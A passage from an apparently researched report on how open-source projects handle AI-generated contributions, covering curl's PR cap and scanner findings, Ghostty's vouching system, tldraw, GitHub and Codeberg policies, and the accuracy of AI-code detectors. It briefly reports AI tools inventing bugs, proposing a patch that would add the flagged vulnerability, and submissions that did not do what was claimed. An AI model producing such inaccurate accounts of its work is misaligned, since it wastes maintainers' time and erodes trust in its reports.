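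curl responded by lowering the number of PRs that any contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. GitHub had offered such a cap since June. Stenberg wanted people to finish each change properly before sending another. The limit also avoids any argument over who used AI, although it slows down a careful regular with five good fixes as much as a stranger with five bad ones.

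### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. Early on 5 November, the team received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that he turned the 45 vulnerabilities into separate public issues over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues.

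| The team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong finding had the issue backwards. Its suggested patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but the scanner was poor at judging how serious the problems were. AI-generated reports in general still confuse bugs with vulnerabilities, though Stenberg notes that human reporters do too. The team confirmed 11% of the findings as vulnerabilities, which is below curl's average for 2026, and 80% were ordinary bugs, almost double the usual 43%. Part of the difference comes from curl's new bar for low severity, because a model trained on curl's past advisories would classify as vulnerabilities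 some cases the team now rejects. An earlier search had a similar result. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, sent 22 issues, and the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the end of the following week.

Many of Anthropic's findings came with a test that reproduced the fault, and some included suggested patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open and nobody had analysed the 23 ordinary ones.

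Stenberg defended joining, arguing that fixing bugs improves curl and that someone else would probably have reported the same ones. But he called the findings trivial, and no user had ever run into these problems. If later batches are similar, he may reconsider curl's participation. It would be better for both sides if the scanner sent minor faults as ordinary bugs, preferably with a working fix, so the team could deal with them at its own pace.

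## Ghostty, tldraw and the hosting platforms: limiting who may contribute

curl's cap of two open PRs applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI. Ghostty, a terminal program, and tldraw, a drawing tool, go further and restrict who may send code in the first place. Neither restriction is a protest against AI, since the founders of both projects use it in their own work. A rule about the person spares maintainers from working out whether a model wrote something, a question that now arises for a large share of all code. GitHub's figures show that an agent wrote the first draft of 17% of PRs in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

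### From disclosure to vouching at Ghostty

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, maintains Ghostty in his free time. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* gives the dates when he tightened Ghostty's rules.

- 19 August 2025: contributors must disclose any AI assistance. Inexperienced people were sending code they hadn't reviewed, and Hashimoto wanted to know how closely to check it.
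- 22 January 2026: outsiders may use AI only on issues that the maintainers have accepted, and the project may permanently block anyone who sends unverified output. Hashimoto reported that bad PRs had increased at least tenfold.
- 15 February 2026: newcomers need a maintainer to vouch for them before they can open a PR.

RedMonk quotes Mitchell Hashimoto's explanation of Ghostty's January rules: "This is not an anti-AI stance. This is an anti-idiot stance." Ghostty's contributing guide says contributors must be able to explain their changes without AI's help, but they may first question an agent about the code until they understand it. Matplotlib's rule on AI-written code is stricter.

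Disclosure let Hashimoto judge how carefully to read a PR, but he still had to read it. With vouching, a project decides who may contribute before any code arrives. In *Vouch*, the documentation for the software he built for this, Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) argues that effort no longer works as a filter, so people a project already trusts should explicitly vouch for others.

### How a stranger gets in, and how someone is listed

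A newcomer to Ghostty goes through these steps:

1. Open a discussion in the "Vouch Request" category and describe the intended change and the reason for it.
2. Keep the request short and write it without AI.
3. Wait for a maintainer to approve it by replying "!vouch".
4. Open the PR. If someone skips the earlier steps, a bot closes it.

People who had contributed before February also had to apply. Approval covers the person, not the change, so the PR should still implement an issue that the maintainers have accepted. Otherwise the maintainers may close the PR or leave it waiting indefinitely. Someone who only wants to report a bug doesn't need a vouch and can open a discussion, which the maintainers turn into an issue once the problem is clear.

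Screening requests first can save a lot of time. Suppose thirty strangers a week want to send a PR, and each PR takes an hour to review. Reading thirty short requests at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the maintainer approves seven, reviewing their PRs takes another seven hours, for a total of nine and a half instead of thirty. But a request reveals much less than the code does, and a current model can easily write a short, casual one. The maintainer may then have to guess whether a person wrote the request, the kind of guess that a rule about who may contribute was supposed to avoid.

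Ghostty denounces people who repeatedly break its rules or submit low-quality work. A maintainer can do this by writing "denounce" and the person's username in a comment, with an optional reason. Vouch then adds the name to a public text file with a minus sign in front, and bots close anything the person posts to the project afterwards. Other projects can set their own copy of Vouch to read Ghostty's file, to block the same people or admit the ones Ghostty has vouched for.

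The guide describes no way to appeal, and entries in the file don't expire. A maintainer can easily delete an entry, but a denounced person would have to ask for this outside the project's forum, because the bots would close a request made there. Mainsail, a control panel for 3D printers that also uses Vouch, is gentler with unvouched contributors, telling them that closing their PR is neither permanent nor a rejection of their work.

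Vouch keeps its list in a plain file that works on any hosting platform. That will matter when Ghostty leaves GitHub, a move Hashimoto (2026) announced in April in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, citing GitHub's repeated outages.

### tldraw closes outside pull requests

On 15 January 2026 Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, announced that the project would soon close all outside PRs automatically. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), published two days later, explains why. The PRs that worried him looked good and passed the tests, and his team had begun merging some. Then he noticed that the contributors almost always ignored the PR template and abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed the contributor agreement. Some had opened dozens of PRs across dozens of projects.

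Other PRs fixed bugs that didn't exist, and Ruiz traced these to his own issues. He had written a command that had Claude turn a few careless words about a problem into a full issue. When Claude guessed wrong, it produced a professional-looking report of an imaginary bug. Ruiz would have caught the mistake when he came back to the issue, but outsiders gave it to their own AI tools and sent him the solution. His old one-line notes, such as "fix bug in sidebar", had never caused this trouble because nobody would put hours of work into them.

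Ruiz argues more broadly that code from outsiders may no longer be worth having. He illustrates this with his own first big contribution to another drawing tool, Excalidraw. He submitted a PR that added more kinds of arrowhead, and the maintainers closed it because he hadn't discussed the idea first. The real work was designing how users would choose an arrowhead at each end of a line. He thinks the code was almost a formality once everyone agreed on that, and that today a maintainer could have a model write it. He therefore wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs, and leave the code to his team.

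This argument gets stronger as models improve. It suits tldraw particularly well because a company runs the project and can hire developers, but it leaves out Zig's main reason for reviewing strangers' patches, which is that a stranger may become a regular contributor. A volunteer project that followed his example would have to find its next maintainers another way. Outsiders also sometimes know things the team can't put in a prompt, such as how the program behaves on hardware the team doesn't own, although they could report this as a bug.

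Ruiz said the closure was temporary and would last until GitHub offered better tools for managing contributions. GitHub has since released several, but it is unclear whether tldraw is accepting outside pull requests again.

Jannis Leidel, the founder of Jazzband, announced in March 2026 that the group, which jointly maintained 84 Python projects, would shut down by the end of the year. Jazzband had let thousands of members change its projects' code directly, on the assumption that the worst likely outcome was somebody merging the wrong PR by accident. Leidel no longer thought such open access was safe amid a flood of AI-generated spam.

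### GitHub's new settings

GitHub released its controls over about eight months.

| Date in 2026 | What a project can do | Who can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Switch PRs off, or reserve them for collaborators | Nobody, or only people with write access |
| 17 June | Cap the number of PRs an outsider may have open at once | Everyone up to the cap, and people on a bypass list beyond it |
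| 29 June | Reserve issues for collaborators | Only people with write access |
| 6 August | Set one cap for all of an organisation's projects | As in June |
| 28 October | Exempt people from the cap automatically | Anyone whose account is old enough, or who has had enough PRs merged in that project |

The February settings are the least selective. If a project turns PRs off, even the old ones disappear from view. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) recommends this mainly for copies of code maintained elsewhere. If a project reserves PRs for collaborators, everyone can still read and comment on them, but only people with write access can open one. To let a newcomer send a single patch, a maintainer must therefore give them permission to change the project's code, which requires far more trust than reviewing a patch does.

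The cap on pull requests avoids this problem. Maintainers can exempt trusted people by adding them to GitHub's bypass list, without giving them write access, and drafts don't count towards the limit. Pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, so users can't get around it by running more agents. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes a setting that saves maintainers of many projects from entering the same limit in each one.

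In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, describes the contributors whom the cap suits best, enthusiastic users who had been sending Homebrew many PRs that needed nearly identical reviews. AI sped this up. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, which builds AI agents, says in the same post that reviewers are more willing to look at a PR when they know its author hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. GitHub chose these comments for its own announcement, but the benefit they describe is believable, because a contributor who can only have two PRs open has a reason to send the best two.

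The cap does much less against people who send one poor PR and disappear. The 1,786 PRs that Raskin and colleagues found flagged as slop came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which had sent only one of them. If these people had no other PRs open, even a cap of one would have let in at least 1,074, or 60%. In practice it would have let in more, because maintainers typically closed these PRs within three days, after which the same account could open another. GitHub concedes that a limit in one project has no effect on someone who sends PRs to hundreds of projects, and is considering controls that work across all of them.

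In a discussion covered by Visual Studio Magazine (2026), developers asked GitHub for a more selective setting that would let people open a PR only if a maintainer had assigned them an issue. GitHub said it could explore this. The setting would enforce something close to Ghostty's rule on accepted issues without a list of approved people, and newcomers could qualify by asking for a task.

### Codeberg limits what it hosts

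Codeberg, the non-profit platform to which Gentoo is moving, restricts projects instead of people. On 22 July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting software that AI mostly wrote (Sneddon, 2026, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*). About half of the members took part. The terms of use now prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. A project that people mostly wrote can still accept an AI-generated patch, although Raskin and colleagues describe the change as a ban on AI-generated contributions.

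The main reason was cost. Donations pay for Codeberg, and AI-written projects were using up its storage and the computing time it provides for automatic tests. A solid-state drive that cost it about €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700. Codeberg also argued that sharing the output of a prompt does nothing to improve the world. It does not plan a mass deletion, and existing projects with an active community or a history older than language models are safe. Projects at risk include those built by autonomous agents and those that use a lot of resources for very few contributors.

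Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, argues in *Codeberg Divides* that the line is vague and probably hard to enforce. He could not say what percentage of his own recent projects a model had written. He would prefer either a clear ban on all AI involvement or rules aimed directly at spam and excessive use of resources. Moderators currently decide what "mostly" means, under pressure from a community that seems to him stricter than the written rule. He wants a hosting platform to be predictable and reasonably neutral, and expects moderate users to leave.

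His objection is sound for the projects in the middle. Suppose a model writes 10,000 lines and a person rewrites 4,000 of them. The model wrote 60% of the resulting lines, but the person may have designed all of it, and the project's history usually won't show who wrote which lines. The exceptions protect many established projects from a wrong guess, but they don't protect someone who starts a serious new project with AI. A limit on storage and test time per active contributor would deal with the costs and apply to everyone equally. Codeberg would still need exceptions for large projects with few developers, and the limit would not satisfy members who object to AI-written software regardless of how much space it takes up.

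### What a vouch is worth

The strictest controls reduce the number of submissions whatever tools people use, and they keep working as models improve. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang accepts this but warns against treating these controls as a security measure, because the worst attacks have come through people or accounts that a project already trusted. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after spending more than two years sending useful work and becoming a maintainer. The Shai-Hulud worm also spread through malicious releases from developers' trusted accounts.

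Jia Tan would have passed every test described here, since the account was old enough, the project had merged many of its patches, and a maintainer would gladly have vouched for it. GitHub's October exemptions would have let the account open unlimited PRs. This is a reason to keep reviewing trusted people's work as carefully as before, not an objection to a cap that is only meant to shorten the queue. When the developers of GRASS, a geographic information system, discussed the cap in August, Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, wrote that he had left the bypass list empty, which would give the project some protection if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account.

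Jazzband's case is different because its members could change code directly. Closing a group that gave thousands of people this power removed a real danger, though the danger came more from the permissions than from AI. Jazzband could have kept its open membership and limited write access, but it would have had to give up the shared maintenance on which it was built.

A project that reads other projects' lists screens contributors only as carefully as the least careful of them. The risk from a mistaken vouch is modest, since it only lets a stranger open a PR that somebody will still review. A mistaken denouncement does more harm because, if three projects read a fourth's list, one maintainer's hasty decision can shut a person out of all four. The other three projects may see no reason listed beside the name, and the person then has to persuade a maintainer who has never dealt with them to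 override the entry.

The list also identifies people by username, so it mainly hurts those who keep their accounts, as curl's bans do. GitHub lets people change their usernames and can release the old ones, so a stranger could inherit somebody else's vouch or denouncement. Projects would lose little by sharing only their vouches and deciding for themselves whom to block.

### Newcomers and people who only report bugs

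Chiang is most concerned about the setting that reserves issues for collaborators, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem. These people can still report problems to Ghostty, which takes bug reports as discussions, and to tldraw, which left its issues open. A project that closes its issues without offering another channel loses information that its maintainers can't easily get from a model, such as a report of a crash that only occurs with one user's files.

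For people who do write code, the effect depends largely on which control a project chooses. A cap on open PRs lets a newcomer send one good patch as quickly as before. If the project exempts people with merged work, the newcomer becomes exempt once that patch is merged. An exemption for account age helps someone who opened an account years ago and never used it, but not a student who joined last month. llama.cpp limited new contributors to one open PR in March 2026, before GitHub offered a cap. If a project reserves PRs for collaborators, newcomers can't submit them unless a maintainer already knows them.

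The game engine Godot still lets newcomers contribute but limits what they can work on. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) requires anyone with three or fewer merged PRs to get permission before adding a feature or substantially reorganising the code. They can fix bugs and improve the documentation without asking, which lets them learn the code and build trust through small changes that are easier to review. Godot also bans substantial AI-generated code, so it still has to detect such code. But the rule for newcomers would work without the ban, and it gives people a clear way to qualify for larger tasks.

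Some maintainers already judge a PR partly by its sender's profile. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, uses data from Raskin and colleagues to count 94 PRs that maintainers or bots closed because of the sender's profile. One bot at Transformers, a library for running AI models, flags new accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many projects in a day. Only 4.1% of contributors whose PRs were flagged protested, which might mean that few of the closures were mistaken, but honest beginners may well leave without protesting, especially if nobody has told them why their PR was closed.

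No study seems to have measured how newcomers have fared since the limits began. The data from Raskin and colleagues end in July 2026, six weeks after the cap appeared, and don't show which flagged authors were first-time contributors. Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate for one-time contributors fell in 2025, before GitHub had any of these controls. Newcomers can therefore do badly even at a project that is formally open to them, if its reviewers are too busy or too suspicious to read their work. A cap might even help them by shortening the review queue. Researchers could compare how many first-time contributors get a PR merged and come back at projects that adopted a cap and at similar projects that did not. GitHub has the records for this, but it released the October exemptions without any figures on how projects use the cap.

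## How maintainers judge whether AI was used, and how far they can know

Maintainers can enforce a ban on AI or a disclosure rule only if they can tell whether a contributor used it, while a cap on open pull requests works without that knowledge. They have five main kinds of evidence: the contributor's own statement, labels that coding tools add to commits, the style of the writing, the account's behaviour, and the contributor's answers during review.

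### What each kind of evidence shows

A contributor's admission is the strongest evidence of AI use, since hardly anyone would falsely claim to have used a model. Silence is much weaker evidence that they didn't use one. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, 13.9% of the PRs that maintainers flagged as slop came with a disclosure of AI use, and contributors disclosed it for another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

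Some coding tools label their own work. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a trailer to the commit message that names Claude as a co-author. The label shows that the tool took part but not how much of the final code it wrote, because people often revise a model's output. A missing label shows very little, because the labels are optional and the defaults change. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Microsoft's code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no such trailers. Students who mentioned AI did so in ordinary prose.

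A long, tidy pull request (PR) description suggests that a model wrote it, though not necessarily the code. A new account that opens several PRs in a short time suggests that somebody is producing them in bulk, but this is weak evidence about any single PR.

A contributor's answers during review show whether they understand the code, but not whether they used AI. Someone who can't explain the code may have copied it from a website, and someone who explains it well may have studied a model's output for hours. Questioning contributors therefore works better for enforcing a rule that requires understanding than for enforcing a ban on AI. It also takes time. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a 2026 hackathon for quantum software, maintainers described having to establish how contributors had used AI even when the work was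 otherwise acceptable.

Maintainers seldom cite firm evidence of AI use. When Raskin and colleagues sorted the reasons for flagging or closing PRs, they found only seven cases in which a maintainer pointed to an explicit trace, such as a commit signed by an AI tool. In 117 cases the maintainer's reason was roughly that the PR looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same reason in another 54. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, more than for any stated reason, though some may have had good evidence without recording it. Many other closures were for ordinary faults, such as a failed build or a fix that didn't work, where it doesn't matter who wrote the code.

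### Why prose is more revealing than code

Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and identified those made by five coding agents from the agents' own labels. They then removed the labels and tested whether software could still separate the agents' commits from the rest. The clearest difference was the length of the commit messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people's messages from the same period.

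The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random agent commit above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector, which looks for words that distinguish agent commits from human ones, scored 0.859 using the commit message alone and 0.716 using the code alone. Adding the code to the message did not improve its score. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, detection from the code alone was barely better than guessing.

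*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found the same pattern in whole pull requests (PRs). Its detector had an F1 score of 0.85 on the title and description but 0.65 on the code. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many AI-made PRs a detector catches with how often its flags are right.

A tool's habits show more in a contribution's description than in its code, because a description has far fewer constraints. Code has to follow the language's syntax and the project's conventions, and automatic formatting removes many of the remaining differences. Two competent authors may well write the same three-line fix. Earlier research on identifying human programmers, however, found that code style was the main clue. Ghaleb suggests that agents differ from humans in this respect because their makers optimise them to write conventional code.

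A rule against AI-written messages is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against AI-written code. This suits the scientific Python libraries, which restrict AI-written messages but mostly allow AI-written code. But it is risky to infer from a message how the code was written, because a contributor who writes a patch by hand and has a model translate the description may look just like someone who generated both.

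### How accurate detectors are

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% for identifying which of five AI agents made a PR. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the detector to flag AI work, but agents made all 33,580 PRs in the test, so the result doesn't show that it can tell AI work from human work. It also recognised only 57% of Claude Code's PRs.

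Ghaleb's later study, *AgenTag*, added 6,618 PRs from people's accounts. Its detector reached an F1 of 0.89 when it used all the available information and was given equal numbers of AI and human PRs. A version that read only titles and descriptions scored 0.85, falling to 0.81 on repositories it had not seen in training. However, Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI tools in 334 of the PRs labelled as human, about 5%, so the detector was trained partly on wrong labels.

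Detectors are much less accurate on tools they weren't trained on. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, their word-based detector scored 0.524 on Claude Code's commits, close to guessing. A second detector, which relied mostly on message length and the size of the change, scored 0.702, but it caught only 0.5% of those commits when its cut-off was chosen using the other agents.

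Scores also change over time. The second detector wasn't retrained, but its score for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The researchers suspect the score dropped because fewer Copilot commits contained its standard templates. A project that relies on a detector therefore has to keep retesting it.

Detectors that examine only code have done worse. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested detectors on 18 programming exercises, each with one human solution and one from each of seven models. Two specialised detectors labelled almost everything AI-generated and recognised none of the human solutions. Djire attributes this to detectors becoming obsolete as models change, but the seven models date from around 2023 and are hardly newer than the detectors, so the failure looks more like poor performance on unfamiliar data. Orel,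 Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, assembled over a million samples from 43 models and likewise showed that existing detectors did poorly outside the languages and kinds of code they had been trained on.

Code written partly by a person and partly by a model is even harder to identify. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) included programs that had produced wrong output until a model corrected them. One detector was right 85% of the time on Python programs corrected by Claude and 53% of the time on those corrected by Llama. Most real contributions are probably closer to these mixed cases than to code that a model wrote from scratch.

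A stronger model doesn't solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on 4,000 commits, and it scored about 0.80, much like the simpler detectors on the same sample. In Djire's test, GPT-5-mini had an F1 between 0.75 and 0.95 when asked directly, but only between 0.25 and 0.40 when told to consider the code's wording and purpose first. These figures are rough because the test included only 18 human solutions, but a maintainer could hardly know beforehand which prompt to trust.

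Detectors are more useful for measuring AI use across many developers than for judging a single contribution. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used one to estimate that AI generated over 30% of American developers' Python functions by the end of 2024. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct such a total without knowing which functions it misclassified, but a maintainer can't use those rates to determine whether the detector is wrong about a particular contribution.

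### How much AI use goes unreported

Li and colleagues counted disclosures of AI use in eight scientific Python projects that all request them in their PR templates. From January to September 2026, the median project had disclosures on 4.56% of its PRs. In eleven quantum-computing projects, only three of which request disclosure, the median was 0.43%. In their survey of the quantum community, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI said they used it for quantum tasks. The survey counted people rather than PRs, and the tasks included reading papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most AI use goes unreported.

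A few people can also distort the count. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 included a disclosure, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 commits with disclosures.

Configuration files for coding agents are another sign of AI use. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 repositories and found many that contained such files but no commits labelled as AI-assisted. It concludes that these projects are more likely to be using agents without leaving traces than to have given them up.

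Contributors may leave an AI disclosure box empty in good faith. Kashif et al. (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 111 developers, of whom 13.5% always declared AI-generated code, 63.1% sometimes did and 23.4% never did. Thirteen said they had reworked the code so much that it had become their own. Another thirteen thought a declaration was unnecessary because using a model was like looking something up in a programming forum.

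### How many accusations would be wrong

At the cut-off Horikawa and colleagues chose, their best detector caught 49.7% of the agents' commits, and 33.2% of its flags were correct. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test, so the detector wrongly flagged about 6.3% of the human commits. The table applies these error rates to 10,000 submissions. The second row uses the share of PRs with traceable AI use in AI research repositories by mid-2026, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports as a minimum. The third row uses a share close to GitHub's September figure for PRs that an agent first drafted.

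| AI-made share | AI-made and flagged | AI-made and missed | Human and flagged | Wrongly accused per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 293 | 297 | 590 | 67 |
| 17% | 845 | 855 | 520 | 38 |
| 40% | 1,988 | 2,012 | 376 | 16 |

As AI use spreads, a flag is more likely to be correct, even though the detector hasn't improved. But in every row, an honest contributor faces a 6.3% risk per submission of being wrongly flagged, and the detector misses half of the AI-made work. A higher headline score doesn't help much. If a detector with Ghaleb's F1 of 0.89 misclassified 11% of AI-made submissions and 11% of human-made ones, 66 of every 100 people it flagged at the lowest share of AI use would be innocent.

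The true number of wrong accusations may be lower than this. In Horikawa's data, "human" only means that a commit had no recognised AI label, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct. A detector that treats long messages as a sign of AI will also repeatedly flag people who explain their changes at length, as many projects ask them to. People's commit messages have grown longer since 2021, so the difference in length between human and AI messages may be shrinking.

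### What a false accusation costs

The best-documented dispute concerns Open TV, an open-source media player. A contributor sent a PR that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the case, found no AI label on the commits and no evidence to establish who was right.

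This accusation is disputed rather than proven false, but it shows why an innocent person would struggle to answer one. Contributors usually have no record that could prove a model wasn't involved. They can explain the code, but a careful AI user could do that too. Hundreds of strangers may also have sided with the maintainer on a page that stays public under the contributor's username.

The harm from a wrong judgment depends on the penalty. If a maintainer closes one PR without comment, an innocent contributor loses some work and may not want to come back. A banned contributor loses access to the project, and a shared blocklist like Ghostty's can spread the mistake to other projects. In the Open TV case, the maintainer could have closed the PR for its size alone, without accusing anyone.

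### How rules handle the doubt

Hora and colleagues collected rules that deal with this uncertainty in very different ways. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the PR description. It doesn't penalise them for using AI, but it rejects PRs on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". Contributors who used AI can avoid this risk by disclosing it, but those who didn't have no such protection, because a truthful denial won't remove the suspicion. They might even be safer claiming to have used AI.

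Kornia, a computer-vision library, has contributors choose between three levels of AI involvement. Work is human-written if AI wasn't involved, AI-assisted if AI helped with things like autocompletion or drafts, and AI-generated if an agent produced most of it. Kornia acknowledges that the line between the last two is fuzzy and doesn't punish anyone for misjudging it. This makes it safer for contributors to answer honestly, and reviewers lose little if someone picks the neighbouring level.

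Other projects define their categories differently. PicoClaw, an AI assistant developed largely with AI, also has three levels, but the lowest covers everything from no AI to a person leading the work with a model's suggestions. A patch with a few autocompleted lines is therefore AI-assisted at Kornia, while PicoClaw puts it in the same category as one written without AI. Actual, a budgeting program, asks for disclosure only if AI generated a "significant portion", which two honest people could easily interpret differently. SHAP, a library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, has Claude itself record whether it worked independently, followed a person's direction or only gave advice. This could make the answers more consistent, but only for people who use Claude.

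Godot, which bans substantial AI-generated code, presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown". This saves maintainers from arguing about autocompletion in small fixes. But even a one-line change can break a game engine, so Godot also considers the code's complexity, the contributor's experience and the risk of merging it.

Requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web, accepts work done with AI but tells contributors to remove any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The two demands fit together, because a co-author tag might suggest that the contributor shares responsibility with a model. Removing the tag also removes the clearest evidence of AI use, though Requests has little need for that evidence. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts the same tag as disclosure. An unlabelled commit can therefore mean that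 the author used no AI, ignored a disclosure rule or obeyed a rule against labels.

Some rules don't depend on knowing who wrote the code. The Requests project permanently bans accounts that send PRs en masse like a bot, whether or not a person runs them. Raskin and colleagues describe a bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, that asks anyone who opens a suspicious PR to add a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. An honest contributor can do this in a minute, and the reviewer gets something useful even if the suspicion was wrong. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, invites people to resubmit if its bot closed their PR by mistake.

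### The case for a rule that nobody can fully enforce

If maintainers can't check disclosures, requiring them seems to burden only honest contributors, which was one reason the Linux kernel's developers dropped their disclosure trailer. The burden depends on how reviewers react. In an experiment described in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), a disclosure in the commit message had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code, although the same reviewers rated identical code lower when its author was supposedly junior. But the participants were used to AI, and the disclosure presented it as a tool, not as the author. Disclosure is riskier in a project whose maintainers may reject a patch because it is labeled as AI-assisted. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) warns that strict policies may lead contributors to avoid disclosing, so a fall in disclosures could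 mean either less AI use or more concealment.

Defenders of such rules can reply that a rule is useful even if maintainers don't catch every breach, because it gives them grounds to act on those they find. If a maintainer notices a tool's signature in supposedly handwritten work, the rule makes the false statement reason enough to close the PR. The false statement also shows that the contributor's other answers may be unreliable. Without a rule, the maintainer could only argue about the quality of the work.

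That argument justifies penalties only when somebody has established a breach, so it supports Rust's rule against dishonesty better than Deno's readiness to reject on suspicion. A detector or a maintainer's hunch can still be a good reason to ask a question or read a patch more closely. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detector scores only to prioritize review.

They also suggest that projects that need to know about AI use should require a trailer and have continuous integration check for it. Like a sign-off check, this catches only omissions. JuMP already rejects PRs that lack a disclosure. A contributor who left it out by accident can add a line and resubmit without being accused of anything.

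## How common each rule is, and what is known of its effects

Most popular projects have no written AI policy, so the projects described so far are unusual in having one. Of the policies that do exist in popular projects, about half require disclosure, as JuMP's does, and about one in seven forbids AI-generated code.

### What 281 policies say

Hora and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched the 2,000 active GitHub repositories with the most stars (bookmarks from users, a rough measure of popularity) for AI rules in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and configuration files for coding agents. They found rules in 245 repositories, about 12%. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations by hand, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig, for a total of 281 policies. Each of the three authors classified a third of the policies. Two of them independently classified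 a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the answers.

| What the policy says | Policies | Share of the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Forbids AI in any contribution | 15 | 5.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 137 | 48.8% |
| Holds the contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
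| Forbids AI in communication | 78 | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI in issues, bug reports or security reports | 41 | 14.6% |

These are shares of the projects that have written policies. Even if all 42 bans on AI code came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only 2.1% of those repositories would have one. The search could miss rules that a project keeps on its website or wiki, so the true number of policies is probably higher.

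Policies most often omit the topics in the lower rows of the table. Only 119 policies mention communication, and 78 of those, about two thirds, forbid using AI for it. The scientific Python libraries, which permit AI code but restrict AI-written messages, are therefore fairly typical of projects that address both. By contrast, no policy exempts contributors from accountability, and projects that use the Developer Certificate of Origin may see no need to repeat that requirement. A few projects ask for much less understanding than LLVM does. Gemini Voyager, for example, tells contributors that they needn't fully understand every line an agent wrote.

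Disclosure rules differ in what they require contributors to disclose. Of the 122 requirements that specify this, 46% require a description of how the contributor used AI, 33% the tool's name and 13% the extent of its use. Only nine require the model version, which the Linux kernel also required until the summer of 2026. Another 13 policies say that contributors needn't disclose anything. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier count, quotes the ClickHouse database project, which compares AI to a keyboard, and the developers of the coding agent Goose, who would find it odd if a contributor hadn't used AI.

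Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures in 281 policies. Closing PRs with little or no review accounts for 91 of the countermeasures (48.4%) and banning users for 39 (20.8%), so at most 32% of the policies include the first and at most 14% the second. Caps on the number of PRs, a complete stop to outside PRs, and public denouncement have attracted the most attention but appear only three times each. The study counts only measures written in policies, so it would miss a cap that a maintainer sets in GitHub's settings without mentioning it in a file.

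### Three ways to frame the problem

Yang and colleagues asked why projects under similar pressure write such different rules. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more projects and communities. Maintainers across the 67 had seven recurring concerns: the burden of reviewing code, empty AI text in discussions, the work of sorting issues, false security reports, rewards that attract bad-faith submissions, provenance and licensing, and hosting platforms that promote AI tools. Maintainers of the security tool Metasploit said some AI-assisted submissions were neat and well formatted but did nothing that their submitters claimed.

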